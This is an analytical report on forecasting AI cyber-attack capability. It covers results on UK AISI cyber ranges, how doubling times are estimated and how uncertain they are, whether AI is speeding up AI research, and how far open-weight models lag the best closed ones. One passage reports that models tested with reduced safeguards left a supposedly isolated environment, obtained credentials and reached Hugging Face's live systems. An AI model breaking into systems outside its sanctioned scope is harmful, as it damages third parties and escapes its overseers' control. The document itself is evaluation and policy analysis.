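The right budget for an evaluation depends on which attackers a planner is concerned about. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results with small budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and results with large budgets about well-funded ones. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months describes progress at a small budget. A government worried about hostile states would also need a series of results at a large budget, but AISI's current tasks are too easy for that.

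### Results from cyber ranges

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to complete a whole attack instead of a single exercise. In its early ranges, the attacker started inside the network and faced no active defenders. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, which is much longer than the longest task in the narrow suite.

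In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version of it, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete the other early range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement between versions of Mythos Preview complicates any trend that gives each model one release date, because abilities can change noticeably without a new release.

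Models could use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they analysed were still making progress at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

#### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no attack route planted by AISI. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps.

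AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Constantin gives the details.

| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

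The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. Even so, the results show a large advance since April, when it was new for a model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

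The table lists running times, which don't directly measure time horizons. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed, but both could already do the task. The savings in time and money may matter a great deal to an attacker, but a doubling time for task length would not reflect them.

#### Why ranges don't give a doubling time

Evaluators need results on many tasks of different lengths to estimate a time horizon, and each range is a single long task. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can solve that range but little evidence of how often it would solve other networks that would take an expert equally long. AISI said it left the ranges out of its time horizons because there were few of them.

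The dates on which models first solve each range don't give a reliable doubling time either. About seven months passed between Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. If Zero Energy would take an expert 40 hours, twice as long as The Last Ones, capability doubled once in those seven months. If it would take 160 hours, capability doubled three times, or once every 2.3 months. Even with an exact human time, the calculation would treat a well-secured network as just a longer version of a weakly secured one. The date is also uncertain, because AISI can't observe a model solving a range until it has built the range and run the test.

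Counting completed steps doesn't help either, because the count has a ceiling, as a percentage does, and some steps are much harder than others. The count can still show where models get stuck, which a pass-or-fail score does not.

Other evaluators have built cyber tests that models have not yet saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

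These scores show a clear improvement, but as percentages they don't give a doubling time. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for AI, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A time horizon would require human times for the challenges, which take a lot of expert time to collect. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours, even if all of them succeeded. The tasks might not stay difficult for long, either. AISI worked on the Zero Energy range for five months, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed.

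## How far ahead a fitted trend can be extended

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After three years of steady growth, that task length would be 6 hours if it doubled every 8 months and 54 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Both doubling times are AISI's for cyber tasks. With METR's latest doubling time for software tasks, 3.6 months, it would be about 270 hours.

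Even a single estimate of the doubling time leaves a wide range of possible growth. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months varied from 4.1 to 5.0 when it left out one model at a time, which implies growth of 150 to 440 times over three years. METR's January estimate of 131 days, for models released since 2023, had an interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 110 to 1,200 times over the same period. Both ranges reflect only uncertainty about the past rate and assume that the rate will not change.

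### A prediction interval for the invented series

The invented series from earlier shows how the uncertainty grows. Its six models came out over 15 months, and the fitted line gave a doubling time of 4.1 months. Extending the line 36 months past the last model, to month 51, gives a base-2 logarithm of 1.99 + 0.242 × 51, or about 14.3, which corresponds to a horizon of about 340 hours.

A confidence interval at month 51 would show where the line itself might be. A planner is more likely to want a prediction interval, which is a range for a model released at that time. It has to allow for the model's own distance from the line as well. With ŷ for the value on the line, the 95% prediction interval is

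ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²).

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. The slope term grows with the square of the distance from the average release date. At month 51 it is 43.5²/157.5, or 12.0, which is more than 90% of the total. The square root of that total is 3.63. Multiplying it by the scatter of 0.284 and the t-value of 2.776 gives a margin of 2.9 doublings, or a factor of about 7 in each direction. The interval runs from 47 to 2,500 hours, or from just over a working week to more than a year of full-time work.

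For the next model, three months after the last, the prediction interval has a margin of 1.1 doublings, compared with 0.7 for the confidence interval. After three years the two intervals are almost the same width, because the effect of a small error in the slope has grown for 36 months.

### When shocks accumulate

The straight-line fit assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. If a developer finds a new training method and releases a model one doubling above the line, the fit still predicts that the next model will be back on the line. That prediction is reasonable if the high score was a lucky measurement, but if the method works, the next model will probably use it too and also land above the line.

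Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed a different model for technologies that improve exponentially, the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of whatever is improving, μ is the average step (the drift) and n is a random shock. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so shocks never fade and their effects add up.

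In the invented series, the five steps between models are 0.9, 0.2, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.2 doublings. Their average is 0.76 and their standard deviation, K, is 0.53. The forecast starts from the last model instead of the line, so after 12 more steps it reaches 5.8 + 12 × 0.76 = 14.9, or about 520 hours. If m past steps are available for estimating the drift, the variance of the error after τ future steps is

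K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from the new shocks, one for each step. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats at every step. With τ = 12 and m = 5, the sum is 12 + 28.8 = 40.8. Multiplying its square root, 6.4, by K and the same t-value of 2.776 gives a margin of 9.4 doublings, or a factor of almost 700 in each direction.

| Time after the last model | 95% interval, straight line | 95% interval, random walk |
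|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38 minutes to 2.9 hours | 31 minutes to 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 2.2 to 17 hours | 29 minutes to 119 hours |
| 24 months | 10 to 200 hours | 35 minutes to 6,700 hours |
| 36 months | 47 to 2,500 hours | 45 minutes to 360,000 hours |

The last model's horizon was 56 minutes, so on the random-walk assumption the data are consistent both with no progress in three years and with a horizon of 180 working years.

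More data would not fully close this gap. If the analyst knew the rate exactly, the straight-line margin would be about 0.6 doublings however far ahead the trend is extended. The random-walk margin after three years would still be 3.6 doublings, a factor of 12, because nobody can know future shocks.

#### Which assumption suits AI models

The two assumptions predict different patterns in the steps. If models scatter independently around a fixed line, an unusually good result makes the step before it large and the step after it small. The correlation between neighbouring steps should then be about −0.5, compared with about zero in a random walk. The steps in the invented series alternate between large and small, with a correlation of −0.8. This favours the line, but five steps are far too few to decide between the two assumptions. If the line is right, the random-walk calculation treats temporary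 scatter as lasting shocks, so its interval is much too wide.

Real series are not much better. Farmer and Lafond had yearly costs for each technology, often for only 15 or 20 years, and found most of the series much too short for the standard statistical test. So they pooled 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each technology, they went back to past years, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before each one, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the random walk predicts, and its forecasts were on average more accurate than those of the straight line, especially over short periods. They also found that years of fast improvement tended to follow one another, which makes errors grow faster.

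But costs are easier to measure than time horizons. Much of the scatter in a series of horizons comes from the choice of tasks and from chance, and these errors don't carry over to the next model as a better training method does. Retesting the same models on fresh tasks would help to separate measurement error, which would disappear, from real gains, since a model that stays above the trend was probably ahead. The arrival of reasoning models looks like a lasting shock, since Epoch AI found that they started from a higher level and that later ones did not fall back to the old trend. A realistic interval for AI probably lies between those in the two columns of the table.

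The invented series may also have too little noise. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise was typically about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so technologies that improved faster were less predictable. In the invented series, the noise is about a third of the rate. This comparison is only suggestive, because none of the 53 technologies improved nearly as fast as AI horizons have.

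### The shape of the curve

Both intervals assume a constant average growth rate. Moss dropped this assumption in the February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together. Moss tried four trends. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, so the doubling time is constant, estimated at 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). In the second, a quadratic curve, the doubling time shrinks steadily. The third, a power law, can bend either way, and the fourth, a saturating curve, levels off.

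All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

| Trend in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
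| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give central dates for a one-month horizon that are ten months apart. For a horizon of 125 years, a level used in forecasts of when AI could take over coding, the dates are more than two and a half years apart. Each range in the table assumes that its curve is right and that the human times are exact, so a planner who is unsure of either needs a wider range than any single row gives. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Fitting it barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about whether such a date exists.

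METR uses an exponential because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes each month, or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Before growth slows, tiny differences in the data can put the fitted ceiling almost anywhere.

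These are good reasons to reject the extremes, but they don't rule out a doubling time that shortens gradually. Kwa objected that Moss's main analysis left out the oldest models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full series best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still had similar scores, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. The choice may therefore be mainly between explanations of the kink rather than between smooth curves.

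The trend's shape could also change because of how people measure long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each action depends on the one before, but Cotra argues that projects lasting months are often collections of shorter tasks that a team can share out. An AI system that reliably did 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself and keeping good records. Its horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need instead. If evaluators switched to that measure, the old doubling time could not be extended on the new scale.

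### A jump, a faster rate or continuing acceleration

When a new model scores far above the trend, there are at least three possible explanations. Progress may have jumped once and then resumed its old pace, the pace may have risen to a new constant level, or the pace may still be rising. One model isn't enough to tell these apart, but they lead to very different levels of capability after three years.

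In the invented series, the old rate adds 0.73 doublings every three months. If the rate doubles after the sixth model, the seventh will be 0.73 doublings above the old line, exactly where a one-off jump of 0.73 doublings would put it. Distinguishing a faster rate from a jump therefore requires later models, which would stay 0.73 doublings above the old line after a jump but rise further above it at the faster rate.

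There appears to be no published estimate of how many models it takes to detect a change in the trend, but a rough calculation is possible. It assumes that models keep arriving every three months with the same scatter, and that the analyst knows when the change happened. The last column gives the number of models needed after the change for about a 90% chance that a standard test will detect the difference.

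| What happens after the sixth model | Horizon after three years, compared with the old trend | Later models needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 0.73 doublings | 1.7 times | |
| Rate rises by half and stays there | 20 times | 6 (18 months) to tell it from a jump |
| Rate doubles and stays there | 420 times | 4 (12 months) to tell it from a jump |
| Rate keeps rising, doubling in the first year | 8,600 times | 8 (24 months) to tell it from a constant faster rate |

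With only two later models, the chance of telling a doubled rate from a jump is about one in four. Waiting for more models is also risky, because in the 12 months it takes to be fairly sure that the rate has doubled, horizons rise to more than seven times what the old trend predicted.

Real cases are harder than this, partly because analysts usually choose the date of the break after seeing the data. If the scatter were twice as large, it would take six models instead of four to tell a doubled rate from a jump. Saturation can also make later models uninformative, as it did for AISI after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored above its trend line.

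How a trend is read can depend heavily on a few data points, as it does for Anthropic's models. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to maintain and points to a pace about 1.9 times the old one.

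In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also matched the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and were probably versions of the same model, so they may add less evidence than two separate models would. If time horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, starting from a doubling time of seven months, then after three years a pace of 1.9 times would give horizons 2.6 times as long as a pace of 1.63 times, before counting the jump.

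Epoch AI's evidence that reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and a faster trend is also limited because the group never tested its curves more than twelve months ahead. A curve that predicts well over one year may still be badly wrong after three.

### What could change the rate

Knowing why progress sped up would help a planner judge whether the new rate will last. But experience with other technologies suggests that fitting capability against a cause of progress, such as computing power, may not give much better forecasts than fitting it against time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A planner who fitted capability against computing power would also have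 to forecast computing power.

#### Compute and training methods

More computing power (compute) can raise capability quickly, but a company can't multiply its spending every year. A model trained with an unusually large amount of compute may therefore produce a jump in capability, after which progress returns to its earlier pace. However, Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years.

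Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is the most likely cause of the earlier speed-up, because its use grew at about the time that reasoning models appeared. Developers began with little compute for it, so they could increase that compute much faster than their total compute. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning would use a sizable share of compute and could grow only as fast as the total.

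That forecast has not yet been settled, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than expected, or something else is now driving the growth.

#### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the improved models can help even more, and the rate of improvement could keep rising. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying performance data for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice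 as fast as before.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But the estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. This industry-wide figure is more relevant to a planner worried about attackers, because attackers can choose any company's model.

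Outsiders can't check much of the argument. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to boost research labour for capability to grow twice as fast. The calculation assumes that better software and more compute each used to supply half the growth in capability. If compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast. If progress in software is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute, tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is of the same order of magnitude.

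Cotra adds that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI assistance has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. If it stops growing, the pace will fall back, and if it grows faster than improvements become harder to find, the pace will keep rising. Refitting a straight line assumes a constant new doubling time, which requires AI assistance to grow about as fast as improvements become harder to find.

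There are serious objections to giving AI most of the credit for the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became much more productive would also buy them more compute for experiments. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would then take more than seven times as much labour, but if experimental compute grew by the same factor as labour, both would need only to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up is below half. If this is right, future progress depends more on budgets and chip supply, which could slow growth even if the models keep getting better at research.

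*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, its speed-up was a single change of rate, and there is no reason to expect another soon. The public data fit this account well, but METR disagrees, partly because of evidence that is not public.

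Google DeepMind's experience is also evidence against a general runaway process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) covered a report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. The News International later reported that DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither has had the kind of outside review that METR gave Anthropic.

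In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of experimental compute would stop AI labour from helping much. A shortage could still begin to matter later. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in much larger training runs, and better research assistants can't make those runs cheap. Progress could therefore accelerate for a year and then slow before a three-year plan ends.

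#### A second signal, from pretraining

OpenAI has published data on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The data are given as log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would equal more than five years at the old one.

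This could be a dramatic change of rate, or it could be OpenAI catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model the company finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have used its spare compute in several quick steps, and the rate would fall once none was left. A series of 13 models from one company gives little evidence either way until several more are released.

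Pretraining also accounts for only part of a model's capability. Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's perplexity departed from its trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A planner therefore can't convert the sevenfold figure into a shorter doubling time for time horizons.

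### How earlier extrapolations turned out

The 2025 paper's long-run trend can now be checked against about 20 months of later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025. A doubling time of 212 days would have taken the best models to about 7 hours by the autumn of 2026, and the published interval of 171 to 249 days gives a range of roughly 5 to 12 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. The task sets differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of two and a half doublings.

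The trend fitted only to models from 2024, with a doubling time of about three months, would have predicted around 100 hours. That was too high by more than one doubling, but closer than the prediction from the trend fitted to six years of data. This doesn't show that recent windows are always better. If reinforcement learning had stopped yielding further gains in 2025, the long-run trend might have been more accurate.

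Individual forecasters have mostly been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra went a little higher in case growth had sped up. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Less than two months after the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

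So far, Cotra's January forecast has been more accurate than the revised one. The 40 hours in METR's November update is at the upper edge of the January range and well below the new guess. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours takes almost five months. A single very uncertain measurement prompted a revision of more than two doublings. The confidence interval for that measurement, of Opus 4.6, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. On the public evidence the revision went too far, though unreleased models may already have longer horizons, and METR's new task set isn't the one Cotra had in mind.

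By contrast, forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. If Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right about the causes, these forecasts were less wrong than they now appear.

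After the assessment, every forecaster in Lifland and colleagues' group moved their expected date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The member with the shortest timeline had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so forecasters using the same new evidence could still differ by more than a year.

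Confident predictions of rapid change have failed too. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within about six months, but it did not. In an older example, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by roughly a factor of three for several decades, as Farmer and Lafond note.

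## From test results to cyber risk

The argument that a short doubling time means fast-growing cyber risk depends on four claims besides the trend itself: test tasks resemble real attacks, success on them carries over to defended networks, attackers can use the models, and harm rises with capability. There is some evidence for all four, but none holds closely enough for risk to grow at the same rate as the horizon.

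### Test tasks and real work

METR's January 2026 note explains why test results tend to overstate AI models' real performance. If a program can score a task, AI companies can also train models on tasks like it. To avoid this overestimate, an evaluator has to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

Most hacking consists of typing commands and reading text, which models do well. Operating a computer by sight shortens their horizons by a factor of 40 to 100, but this matters mainly for attacks that involve clicking through unfamiliar programs, such as a company's payment system. A drop that large would cut a cyber horizon of 16 minutes to between 10 and 24 seconds.

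#### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts suggest and grow more slowly. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research, Naam estimated horizons of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. A projection that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. When Naam compared projected and internal horizons for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

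Much of this gap may arise because the figures measure different things. The 26.7 hours is a projection, not a METR measurement. If the usual fivefold difference still holds, METR's latest 50% horizon of about 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

METR's times are also for people new to a project. If the OpenAI figure refers to the company's own researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours, which is 5 to 18 times as long, the range METR found in its test with contractors. That would reduce the gap to a factor of two to eight.

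Impossible tasks, which come up in one of the criticisms that Naam answers, could matter just as much. If 15% of the tasks people give to AI at work are impossible as described, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the slope of β = 0.6 used earlier, the 94% horizon is about a tenth of the 80% horizon. Together, these differences could account for the whole gap, although the last two are guesses about OpenAI's tasks.

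Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. But OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 in seven months, which implies that the horizon doubled every 2.8 months if β = 0.6, or every 4.6 months if β = 1. METR's figure of 3.6 months lies between the two. Most of the gain may have come before June, which would fit Naam's finding. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

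Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but it is weaker evidence that the doubling time is wrong.

#### How hacking differs from office work

Hacking skill may carry over from tests to the real world better than research skill does, because success is easy to check. An attacker who has gained control of a machine knows it at once, and a model can learn from the same signal in training. Other parts of a criminal operation, such as choosing victims, staying hidden and collecting the money, are harder to practise.

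Attackers can also accept much lower reliability. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but a criminal with a thousand possible victims may be content with 10%. With β = 0.6, a model's 10% horizon is almost 40 times as long as its 50% horizon, if the success curve still holds at such low success rates. The 80% horizons that AISI and Naam use may therefore understate what such an attacker could do.

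### Networks with defenders

The first networks that AISI used to test whole attacks were easier to attack than well-run real ones. One of them, The Last Ones, has a planted route and no active defenders. It also has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

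AISI has since added some of the missing protections. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes a range called Doing Life, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and signed network traffic. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed the 23-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 3 of 10. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that version, in 1 of 10 attempts.

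Neither model solved Zero Energy in 12 attempts. Faisal reports AISI's conclusion that neither can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Twelve failures are not strong evidence for this, because a model with a 10% chance of success would fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. Two GPT-6 models solved the range in every completed run, so the task is possible for AI.

A security team would still make a large difference. Suppose that each of the 23 steps in Doing Life carried a 5% risk that someone noticed the intruder and shut it out. A model able to complete every step would finish only 31% of the time, or 9% of the time if the risk at each step were 10%. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

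A noisy attack helps defenders only if someone responds in time. The fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so a similar attack could start after staff went home and finish before they returned. Many organisations also lack the protections that AISI's harder ranges include. Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so results on weakly defended networks are relevant to a large share of real victims.

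AI models have also broken into at least one real network, by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the models obtained login details, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The incident shows that these skills can work outside a simulation.

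In August, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that AI exploits existing security gaps on a larger scale but does not yet provide access to systems with sound basic security. Zero Energy has since weakened that conclusion, at least for the best closed models and unmonitored networks.

### Who can use the models

Developers of closed models can monitor customers, ban them and withdraw a model, but nobody can do this once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download. Defenders can therefore use the open-weight lag, the delay before freely downloadable models match the best closed ones, to prepare.

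In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag for cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. It gave each model five attempts at 70 of its narrow cyber tasks and compared open models with closed models that had similar success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

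#### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI measures the lag on a cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. The general method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It chooses these numbers so that the predicted score on each benchmark,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

comes as close as possible to the actual score. Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model needs results on only some of the benchmarks, because the others' difficulties are on the same scale.

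Epoch AI adapted this method in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, collections of hacking puzzles, and tests in which a model must exploit known flaws in real software. It adjusted for faulty or impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, for instance, it treated 65% as the highest possible score, because some of the flaws cannot give an attacker full control.

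The index mostly measures how well models build exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a weakness. It has much less on finding weaknesses and only one benchmark specifically about defence. Its units are arbitrary, so it has no doubling time. Epoch AI instead reports how many months a model is ahead of the trend or behind the leaders. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

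On this index, the best open model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research's own study found a lag of about 5.7 months. AISI's latest figures, published in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), come from its new ranges.

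| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in the study | Hacking tasks with human times | About 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
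| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Three harder ranges | About 4.5 months |

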